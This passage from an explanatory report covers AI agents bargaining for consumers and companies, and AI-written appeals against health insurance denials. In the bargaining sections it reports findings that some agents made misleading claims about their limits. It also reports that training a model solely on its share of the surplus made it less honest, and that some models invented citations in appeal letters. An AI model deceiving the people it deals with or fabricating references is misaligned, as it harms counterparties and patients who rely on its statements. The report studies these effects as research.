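Most individuals deal with institutions as buyers. If the seller's model matters more than the buyer's, companies have a stronger reason to invest in a good one. With the discounts Zhu and colleagues measured against a strong seller, a household that bargains each year over goods that retail for $2,000 in total would save about $60 by replacing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-R1. A retailer that sells goods that retail for $10 million to buyers with strong agents would gain about $1.1 million from the same change, if its sales volume stayed the same. The household could hardly justify spending an afternoon testing models and instructions for that saving, while the retailer could justify spending months.

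A company can also learn from every negotiation. If it talks to 100,000 customers' agents a year, it can try two ways of answering and keep whichever earns more, as Instacart tried different prices on its shoppers. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models won between 0.9 and 6.3 points less of the surplus when the opponent's messages revealed its attitude than when they were uninformative. Warm messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure also made them bargain worse. The wording never changed the simulator's offers, so a company might gain just by changing its agent's tone.

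But these experiments leave out one of the buyer's best options, shopping elsewhere. TERMS-Bench and the supply contract tests gave both sides nothing if they failed to agree, and each buyer in the tests by Zhu and colleagues faced a single seller. If another shop sells the same sofa for $400, the buyer has no reason to pay the first shop more than that, so the buyer's reservation price falls from $460 to $400 and the surplus from $80 to $20. The first shop's agent can then win at most $20, however skilful it is. An agent that compares many shops in a few seconds may therefore help a buyer more than one that haggles well with a single shop.

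That does little for someone with only one internet provider at their address. It also assumes that the other shops will deal with the agent, but retailers can refuse. Many sellers set fixed prices and do not bargain, so even the most capable agent can only accept the price or decline it.

### Whether cheaper models close the gap

TERMS-Bench gives some reason to doubt that good bargaining requires the most expensive model, which would give companies a lasting advantage over most households. GLM-5.1 won about as much of the surplus as Claude Opus 4.6 and cost much less to run. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro and better than GPT-5.4, both among the more expensive models. In the hardest fifth of the negotiations, where the surplus was small or the opponent tough, Gemma came second and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to fifth.

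NPR reports that the agent Muse has a free version, while OpenAI includes its agent, Dots, in a $100 subscription. The tests included neither agent, so they don't show whether the more expensive one bargains better.

The benchmark probably makes cheap agents look better than they would be in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues had models reason for as long as possible before every message if their settings allowed it, and the provider of a free service has good reason to limit that. The weakest models also did worse when the test used real price histories from Amazon, with a much narrower range of possible deals. GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus fell from 19% to 9%, while the stronger models tended to gain.

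Even if a good agent were free, people would still have to choose it. Price is a poor guide, since GPT-5.4 cost more than GLM-5.1 and won 16 points less of the surplus. Experience may not help much either, because the people Haiku represented in Project Deal rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs. A retailer can compare its profits under two models and switch to the better one, but a customer who paid $22.50 for something a better agent would have got for $20 has no similar record to check and may keep the worse agent for years.

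## What instructions and private information change

Two people with the same model can get very different deals because they instruct their agents differently or because one agent knows something the other doesn't. Researchers have measured both effects by having equally good models bargain with each other.

### Instructions for selling the same car

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote separate instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents won more of the surplus.

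In eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, 299 people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained over a car, and a separate group of 304 bargained themselves. Everyone had the same facts and the same goal, and all the agents ran on the same model, so differences in taste or budget could not affect the price. eLLMo offers companies simulated shoppers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that instructions matter.

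The agents' deals varied slightly more than the people's, though they should have varied less if the model alone decided the outcome. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher, which makes the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically lie from the average, only about 8% larger. Equal splits of the surplus fell more sharply, from about 35% of the deals between people to about 14% of those between agents. Roughly 73% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus depended on who had written the two sets of instructions.

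In Imas and colleagues' analysis, individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%. Some patterns also reversed when agents did the bargaining. eLLMo reports that among sellers, women did worse than men when bargaining in person, but women's agents did better than men's, although the agents had no information about anyone's gender.

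Imas and colleagues use the term machine fluency for a person's skill in instructing an agent so that it pursues what the person wants. eLLMo treats fluency as whatever the measured traits don't explain, but that remainder would also include luck and perhaps how long someone spent testing their instructions. This treatment also conflicts with the paper's abstract, which reports that people's characteristics partly predict their fluency. Even if everyone had the same agent, differences in this skill could add to agentic inequality, the differences in outcomes that come from unequal access to capable agents.

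Someone who is bad at instructing an agent may not realize it, because the agent can follow the instructions and still miss what the person wanted. Imas and colleagues call this risk specification hazard. For example, a seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible" might put a quick, friendly agreement ahead of a high price.

Findings differ on whether instructions matter more than the model. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books, and the researchers reran the market dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Anthropic's earlier market, Project Deal, had found no significant effect from aggressive instructions.

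Part of the explanation may be how much the instructions varied. Imas and colleagues collected complete strategies from hundreds of people, and some of those strategies were presumably bad. In Project Deal, Anthropic prepared each agent's instructions from an interview, so no agent had to work from a badly written strategy. If so, a service that interviews its customers and writes the instructions for them could remove much of the disadvantage of low fluency.

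*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a larger competition, in which participants wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Aggressive agents were more likely to end up without a deal, according to Walsh, who described the competition for MIT Sloan. But people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways too, so warmth may not fully explain their agents' results.

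### When one side knows the other's limit

Suppose a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. A seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for $1.95 and refuse to go lower. The buyer gains five cents by accepting and nothing by refusing. A buyer who does not know the seller's limit cannot safely do the same, because an offer below that limit will lose the deal. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will get most of the surplus.

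*Used Car Salesbots?* reports the opposite for all five models it tested. Each model bargained against itself over cheap groceries and household goods, 80 times for each arrangement of information. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price at the same time and sent a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between their prices. An informed agent knew both reservation prices, while an uninformed one knew only its own and the range containing the other.

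The table shows the seller's advantage, which is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Zero means an even split, and a negative number means the buyer got more.

| Model | Only the seller informed | Only the buyer informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -0.41 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | -0.41 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.33 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | -0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | -0.17 | +0.30 |

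With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the informed seller got 29% of the surplus and the uninformed buyer 70%, with the rest lost to failed negotiations. On the bag of rice above, that means a price of about $1.29.

Not knowing the other side's limit seems to have helped agents by making them open more aggressively. In the experiment, the seller's limit for rice could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. If the limit is $1.80, a buyer's agent that knows this will seldom bid less, but one that knows only the range may start near $1.20. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit in 66% to 71% of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. They made larger concessions afterwards but still finished ahead. The paper likens this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because when one side cannot concede, the other has to.

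The informed agents contributed to the result by opening slightly less aggressively and conceding more than when both sides had full information.

Honesty did not hold the informed agents back. GPT-5.2, one of the five models in the test, also served as the judge and scored the informed agents' claims about their own limits from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents' credulity averaged 2.3 to 2.7, between weighing the other side's claims critically and tending to trust them. The informed sellers did worse even though a misleading seller and a fairly trusting buyer should produce a high price. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments similarly but classed more statements as outright lies, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

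When the researchers removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 exchange only prices, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while uninformed sellers kept nearly all of theirs. The misleading claims in the messages did not give the informed side an advantage.

The experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) are too limited to show that a customer is better off knowing nothing. Each model negotiated only with itself, a deal was always possible, and Qwen3-8B, a smaller model the researchers used for training, did not show the effect. The paper also cites an earlier study by Deng and colleagues (2024), which found that language models could exploit private information when bargaining over a price.

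A company can also use what it knows without having a language model negotiate. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which machine learning set a personal price for each customer. Dubé and Misra estimated that this raised profit by 19% over the best single price and cut customers' total surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of customers got a lower price. So a buyer still has good reason to keep their reservation price secret, particularly from a seller that sets a price and won't negotiate.

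### Priorities and bargaining power

Many deals involve more than a price. A car buyer may care most about the interior, and a dealer who knows this can offer the better interior in return for more money. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether agents make such trades by having them bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some versions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The scores below run from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

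| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is well outside the margin of error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect.

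The agents had understood the information, as their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But sellers' agents then gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. The average final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or the interior and deals where the buyer did. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did.

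The researchers tried to fix this by requiring each agent, before every offer, to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return. Among informed agents, the requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which are no longer among the strongest models, but *Used Car Salesbots?* found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

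Bargaining power also depends on what each side can do if the talks fail and how soon it needs a deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) varied both in the sale of a house, with a seller who would take as little as $225,000 and a buyer who would pay up to $235,000. When neither side had a special advantage, people typically settled at $230,000. Two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus.

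Giving one side more power did little to move the price in that side's favor. GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios that included details of the house, whichever side was stronger. GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000 in all of them. o4-mini settled at $235,000 when the buyer was strong and about $226,000 when the seller was strong, the reverse of what one would expect.

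Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small OpenAI models that are now old. The newer models in Liang and Xu's supply contract tests responded strongly to the cost of delay. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business-school negotiation cases, found that leading models perform at the level of MBA students. Ignoring bargaining power therefore looks like a weakness of those older models, but some much newer ones still fail to profit from private information.

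Even fair instructions can prevent a deal when the agents have different information. Suppose both agents must split the surplus on a sofa equally, and both know the shop would take $380. The shop's agent estimates the sofa is worth $480 to the buyer, so it considers $430 fair. The buyer's agent estimates $420, so it will pay no more than $400. They fail to agree, although both believe a deal would be worthwhile. Xie analyses this problem in a theoretical model and suggests that verifying the disputed information can make the trade possible. Proving that the shop's agent follows a fair rule would not help here, because the agents disagree about what the sofa is worth.

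### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People can hand over only part of a negotiation to an AI. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips. Each colour had a different private value for each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it.

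All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants played one game with each and decided on each turn whether to use its help. The comparison with people playing alone comes from an earlier experiment with 72 people.

| Help available | Group's share of the possible gains | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
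| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

Groups with a delegate did best, but more than twice as many people preferred the adviser. Many of them wanted to stay in control. The delegate's lead over people playing alone is not statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons, so it may be partly due to chance.

In the delegate games, people who made their own offers did at least as well as those who used the delegate, averaging 21.8% of the possible gains compared with 20.1%. People in games without AI averaged 17.9%. These differences are also uncertain, but a plausible reason for them is the delegate's tendency to propose larger, less even trades that left both sides better off. People with the adviser sent its suggested offer unchanged only 71% of the time, and their edits removed some of those trades. Haggling over a single price offers no opportunity for such trades.

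The experiment also doesn't show that people should delegate every decision. People who could use the delegate did so for just under half of their offers and about a quarter of their replies. In simulations where the agent played for all three people, groups got 59.5% of the possible gains, no more than the mixed groups did.

The agent in the game also knew exactly what each chip was worth to its player, which real customers can rarely tell an agent. In Project Swap, each participant had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. The agent's ranking of the books agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents, though they traded well, lacked information about the people they represented. A mistake about what the person wants matters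 more for a car than for a free book, and someone who leaves the whole negotiation to an agent loses the chance to notice it before the deal is done.

### Bargaining thousands of times

A company that compares two sets of instructions needs enough negotiations to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the price of the same car varies from one negotiation to the next with a standard deviation of $1,000, and a new set of instructions would earn the seller $100 more on average. A common rule of thumb gives the number of negotiations the company needs with each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

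$$n \approx 16 \times \left(\frac{1000}{100}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

That makes 3,200 negotiations in all. A company that negotiates 100,000 times a year would complete them in about 12 days, and the better instructions would then be worth $10 million a year to it. A customer who buys a car every five years would need 16,000 years to complete them, and would then save $100 per car.

This arithmetic shows what repeated bargaining makes possible, but none of these experiments measured a company tuning its instructions against real customers. Some large firms could already be collecting the data needed to do so, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use negotiating agents, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

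A company with enough computing power can go further and train the model itself. *Used Car Salesbots?*, which comes closest to measuring the effect, trained Qwen3-8B on simulated negotiations and rewarded it only for its own share of the surplus. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method. With the more effective method, the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money on average. The seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points on the four-point scale, although nothing in the training rewarded deception.

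Training a buyer's agent worked about as well, cutting prices by 45% of the surplus. But the opponent in each case was the same small model without the training. A better buyer's agent would refuse a price above its limit, so the gains would probably be smaller. When the researchers trained the model in both roles against itself, the results favoured the seller and the agents reached fewer deals, which wasted up to 14% of the surplus.

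Companies also have a reason not to charge as much as they can. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester with customers who had recently paid a higher price for something that the firm later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's best customers. Instructions written only to get the best price today would not account for this loss. The risk is smaller for an internet provider whose customers have no other provider to switch to.

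Customers can gain some of the advantage of repetition by using the same agent as many other people. Meta's Muse has millions of users, so Meta could test different instructions, as a retailer can, and give everyone the better ones. It could also learn how a particular company's agent responds, which no single customer could practically do. It is unknown whether any developer does this. People who write their own instructions for a general-purpose model can still rehearse, as the participants in *Agentic Interactions* did, but they have to guess how the company's agent will behave.

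## AI-written appeals against automated denials

An insurance contract already sets out what the insurer owes, so a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation has to show that the insurer got it wrong, rather than negotiate a price. Disputes of this kind are best documented in American health insurance, because federal rules make many insurers publish how often they refuse to cover treatment and how often they reverse a refusal on appeal.

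### From request to outside review

When a doctor recommends back surgery, many insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must agree to pay before the operation. They usually cannot see the medical record, so they rely on a summary from the doctor's office, often prepared by staff without clinical training, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Software may compare the request with the plan's coverage rules and approve it immediately. Otherwise, a reviewer at the insurer decides. In 2025, insurers had about two weeks to answer an ordinary request, but the median answer took about a day, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a report from the non-profit health research group KFF.

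If the insurer refuses prior authorization, the patient may go untreated. The insurer sends a denial letter, and the patient or the doctor can then file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer stands by its decision, the patient may be able to file an external appeal to an independent reviewer. Insurers can also refuse a claim, meaning a bill for treatment the patient has already had, and this can leave the patient in debt.

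### Where insurers use AI

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states and found that 84% were using AI for some purpose. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that 37% used it for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The software often checks whether a patient meets the requirements, recommends a decision and drafts the letter. These are percentages of insurers, so they do not show how many refusals began with an AI recommendation.

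The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program developed by a UnitedHealth subsidiary. The families of two dead patients sued in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay, in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The order granted all or part of the families' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order did not decide whether the allegation is true.

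Optum, the UnitedHealth division responsible for nH Predict, says the program only helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes the company as saying that the lawsuit has no merit. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing over UnitedHealth's defences in August 2026.

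A second allegation concerns EviCore, which reviews requests for insurers. ProPublica reported in 2024 that EviCore could adjust its algorithm in ways that led to more refusals, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* (2025). EviCore replied that its technology speeds up decisions and spares patients unnecessary care, and that doctors can appeal.

National figures do not show a surge in refusals as AI spread. On the federal marketplace, where people buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, insurers refused 17% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2021 and 19% in 2024. These averages do not rule out a sharp rise for one treatment or one insurer, and the published data do not break refusals down by type of care.

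Since January 2026, Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, has also been testing AI in prior authorization for selected services in six states. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) lists skin substitutes and electrical nerve stimulators among those services.

### How often patients appeal and win

Insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or roughly three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these plans' prior authorization denials and won four out of five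 appeals. The table compares these results with KFF's 2025 figures for the largest insurers, including figures for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

| Decision and type of plan | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, marketplace, 2024 | 19% | under 1% | 34% |
| Prior authorization, marketplace, 2025 | 18% | no figure | 43% |
| Prior authorization, Medicaid, 2025 | 14% | no figure | 47% |
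| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | no figure | 67% |
| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 81% |

The 82% success rate often quoted for appeals is the 2023 figure for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage. Patients lose most marketplace appeals, which involve different kinds of decisions. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing marketplace claims, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or a missed deadline, and 13% concerned services the plan excludes. A strong medical argument cannot win coverage for an excluded service. Prior authorization disputes are more often about whether the patient needs the treatment, and the doctor can send records that were missing the first time.

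Many mistakes in claims are also corrected before anyone counts them. KFF does not count a refused bill as a denial if the hospital corrects it and the insurer then pays. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a study of a large set of claims, found that insurers later reversed about half of their refusals of doctors' bills and between 64% and 71% of those of inpatient bills. The claims that reach a formal appeal may therefore be the harder ones.

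The type of decision explains only part of the gap. Marketplace patients won 43% of their prior authorization appeals, only nine points more than for claims, while Medicare Advantage patients won 67%. One difference is that a Medicare Advantage plan that rejects an appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the federal health department suggested that this gives plans a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. Marketplace patients have to request independent review themselves, and they did so after only 4% of failed appeals. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of consumers thought they had a legal right to such a review.

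The drop in the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals, from 81% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, may come mostly from a change in method. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes partial reversals as successes, while the 2025 figure covers ordinary requests to six large insurers, weighted by membership.

These rates don't measure how many refusals were wrong. People may appeal mainly when they have a good case, and a reversal sometimes means only that the doctor finally sent the right document. Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the original decision, but their reversal rates also vary. They reversed more than a fifth of the cancer drug refusals that reached them under Medicare's drug plans, according to Vanderbilt Health. A four-state study cited by KFF found that reviewers reversed almost half of all the refusals they examined, but 30% of those for cancer genetic tests.

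### From a denial letter to an appeal

Appealing a denial takes hours of research, often while the patient is ill. Several services now use AI to reduce this sludge, or administrative friction.

Counterforce Health, in North Carolina, asks patients to upload their denial letter and insurance policy. Its AI models identify why the insurer refused, search the policy for terms that favour the patient, check medical journals and records of earlier insurance reviews, and draft a letter that cites what they find. The service also sends copies to state insurance regulators so regulators can spot patterns of refusals, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Counterforce is developing a voice agent to phone insurers for patients.

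Claimable, which launched in 2024, covers a fixed list of about 90 treatments. Its appeal letters combine the patient's account with clinical studies, insurance law and plan policies chosen to fit the drug, illness, insurer and reason for denial. To keep the model from inventing facts, the developers restricted it to a library of material they had selected. Adding a new illness to that library used to take months and now takes days. Claimable sends the letters to the insurer's appeals department and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists, which puts pressure on the insurer regardless of the argument's quality.

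Sheer Health relies more on people. Its app connects to the patient's insurance account, and both AI and staff answer questions about bills. The company will also handle disputes for a fee. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida who learned two days before back surgery that his insurer would not pay. An appeal with his doctor and a letter he wrote with a chatbot both failed. Sheer then found a coding error in his medical records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later. A more persuasive letter would probably not have helped, because the problem was in the records.

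### Who pays

Claimable charges patients about $50. Awesome Capital (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that about 4,000 patients had used the service by April 2026 and that the company says it has recovered more than $30 million in refused care. If both figures cover the same people and three quarters of them won, the average successful appeal was worth about $10,000. One of the company's early investors told Bloomberg that selling to patients alone does not work at scale, even though few patients would hesitate to pay $50 for a good chance of recovering that much.

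Drug makers have the money and the incentive to fund appeals, since they lose a sale whenever a prescription for one of their brands is refused. Claimable had signed deals with four of them by April 2026. It now sells a version of its service to drug companies and health systems, which can refer patients to it after a refusal. Claimable (2026) says in its announcement of that version that more than 70% of referred patients file an appeal. That is far more than the three in a thousand who appeal marketplace claims, but these patients already had help, so the figure does not show what the general public would do.

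The software engineer Holden Karau founded Fight Health Insurance after a car hit her scooter and left her with a lot of paperwork. The service is free for patients but charges medical practices and the drug makers' teams that help patients get coverage. Counterforce is also free and is funded by grants. Its founder, Neal Shah, told Axios that drug companies had been in touch, and that Counterforce might eventually charge clinics and make money from its growing database of insurance claims (*RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials*, 2025).

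Funding from drug makers could skew help with appeals towards expensive medicines. A patient who needs more physiotherapy has no manufacturer to fund their appeal. Some denials also steer patients towards a cheaper drug that works as well, which keeps premiums down for everyone. A service paid by the maker of the more expensive drug has little reason to tell the patient that the insurer may be right.

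Patients also give up some privacy. An appeal can contain a diagnosis, a history of failed treatments and an account of how the illness has affected the patient's life. Claimable says its record-keeping meets the standards of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and that the reports it gives corporate clients leave out patients' names. But HIPAA generally does not cover a chatbot that patients choose for themselves, so someone who pastes a denial letter into one may have much weaker protection. Sending the letter to a journalist also discloses these details.

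### Success rates and the quality of the letters

Counterforce said 70% of its appeals succeed, according to ABC11's *RTP-based company using AI to fight health insurance denials*. Claimable's reported success rate has varied. The company reported 80% for its pilot, its chief executive said 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, and Bloomberg reported about three in four in April 2026. A day later, the company announced a rate of more than 80%, but only for "established conditions".

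Even if these figures are accurate, they do not show that AI made appeals more successful. A success rate of 75% is more than double the rate for marketplace claims but lower than the 2024 rate for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, so judging the letters requires knowing which insurers and kinds of refusal the customers faced. The services may also attract people with strong cases, and Claimable takes only treatments for which it has collected evidence. A fair test would randomly assign patients with similar refusals to an AI-written appeal or an ordinary one. Mello and colleagues say that solid evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance is still scarce.

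Researchers have instead examined the letters, mostly those for prior authorization requests, which make much the same argument as an appeal. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write letters for 45 invented cases. They scored the 135 letters on criteria such as accuracy, medical argument and the record of earlier treatments. All three models averaged more than 97% of the possible marks, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. But the letters consistently lacked details that insurers need to process a request, such as billing codes and how long the authorization should last.

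Those gaps matter because so many refusals are administrative. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote about kidney drugs. The medical reasoning was strong in 26 letters, but six had the wrong diagnosis code, usually one for the wrong stage of the disease.

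AI-written appeals can also cite references that do not exist. *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures* (McCarthy, Ramalingam et al., 2026) tested four older models by having them write appeals for a simulated radiology case. In the letters, 80% of the references from the three offline models and 29% of those from ChatGPT-4o were invented. Four radiologists each read all 12 letters without knowing which model wrote them, and flagged false or unsupported statements in 16 of their 48 assessments. They also disagreed widely about the letters' quality, which suggests that a layperson would find it hard to judge one.

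Newer models do much better. In the kidney study, 27 of the 29 letters cited valid references. Of the other two, one cited data on a different drug and one had a broken link. The researchers also found a letter that supported its request with a trial of an unrelated anaemia drug. An insurer's reviewer who noticed this might distrust the rest of the letter. Shah has said Counterforce never invents information, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. That would be very unusual for any language model, and a careful patient would still check every citation.

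None of the three studies involved sending a letter to an insurer, so they do not measure how many would have succeeded. The models also received a complete, well-organized medical history, which a patient at home may not have.

### What more appeals would change

Because so few people appeal, a tool that gets more of them to try could matter more than one that writes better letters. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals. If patients appeal 1% of them and win 45% of those appeals, a success rate between those for marketplace and Medicaid prior authorization in 2025, the insurer reverses 4.5 refusals on average. If they appeal 20% and win at the same rate, it reverses 90.

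The extra 190 appeals may be weaker, however, since the ten people who would have appealed anyway may have had the best cases. In the table, the success rate for those ten stays at 45%, and the rate for the other 190 varies.

| Appeals filed | Success rate of the extra appeals | Refusals reversed | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none filed | 4.5 | 45% |
| 200 | 45% | 90 | 45% |
| 200 | 20% | 42.5 | 21% |
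| 200 | 5% | 14 | 7% |

Even if only one in twenty of the extra appeals succeeds, three times as many patients get their treatment paid for. A falling success rate therefore doesn't prove that the tools have failed. But in the last row the insurer also has to read 186 appeals that fail, and a large number of those could delay the good ones.

The extra appeals might also be stronger than expected, because people may fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case, such as being in intensive care or not knowing they are allowed to. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, fears that insurers could use AI to pick out expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal or to live long enough to finish an appeal. In PBS News Hour's *How patients are using AI to fight denied insurance claims* (2025), she says the data would make this easy but offers no evidence that an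 insurer has done it. If an insurer did this, the denials that now go uncontested would include some of the worst.

Appeals alone would still leave most refusals in place. If an insurer saves $1,000 per refusal and patients win 45% of their appeals, 1,000 refusals save it $995,500 when patients appeal 1% of them and $910,000 when they appeal 20%. These figures leave out the cost of handling appeals, which might worry the insurer more than the additional $85,500 it loses in reversals.

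### AI on both sides

Mello and colleagues see advantages in AI for both insurers and patients. Insurers approve most requests, so software could approve the clear cases immediately and leave staff more time for the others. AI could help doctors' offices submit complete requests, which would prevent some denials. It could also draft appeals and identify the denials that insurers are most likely to reverse.

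A program that predicts whether a doctor's appeal will succeed is trained on the insurer's past decisions. If the insurer has always rejected appeals for a certain treatment, the program will predict failure, and the doctor's office will spend its time on other cases. The insurer then receives fewer appeals for that treatment and has less reason to change its policy, even if the policy is wrong. An insurer's own system can also repeat old mistakes if it is trained on past decisions as though they were all correct.

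Patients often have to appeal decisions that nobody has properly explained. Predictive models reveal little about why they recommend a refusal, and fewer than a quarter of the insurers in the 2024 survey told doctors when they had used AI. Some models also lack important facts. For instance, a program that estimates when someone can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely has data on whether anyone at home can look after them. The patient can supply that fact in an appeal, but only if they realise it is missing.

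Oliva expects insurers to answer better appeals with better AI, and points out that patients and doctors have fewer resources to keep up. She would rather see rules that make the first decision accurate. Mello and colleagues also direct most of their recommendations at insurers. They want insurers to test their tools, report what they use them for, and most closely scrutinize any tool that could wrongly flag a request for denial. Because one large insurer has around 1,000 AI tools, Mello and colleagues doubt that anyone there can oversee them all.

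### Rules that require a human decision

Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have banned insurers from letting AI alone refuse prior authorization or decide that care is not medically necessary. Arizona's law has much the same effect because it requires a licensed medical professional to review the refusals. It does not mention AI, so it would also cover refusals by an ordinary computer program. A bill in Pennsylvania would require a human decision whenever an insurer or a hospital uses AI. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and the Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI.

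Such a rule may change little if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. Mello and colleagues warn that an AI summary can shape reviewers' opinions before they have looked at the case, and that they may lack the time to examine it properly or be under pressure to agree with the software. They propose a stricter rule under which AI could approve simple requests, but a medical professional would assess complex ones without an AI summary or a recommendation to refuse. Insurers would save less time than they hoped. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since a regulator would need to know what was on the reviewer's screen.

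Someone needs to check patients' AI-written appeals as well. Carmel Shachar, who directs a health law clinic at Harvard, told Stateline that a patient may be impressed by an appeal that misstates the medical facts, because most patients are not medical experts.

### The order against DoNotPay

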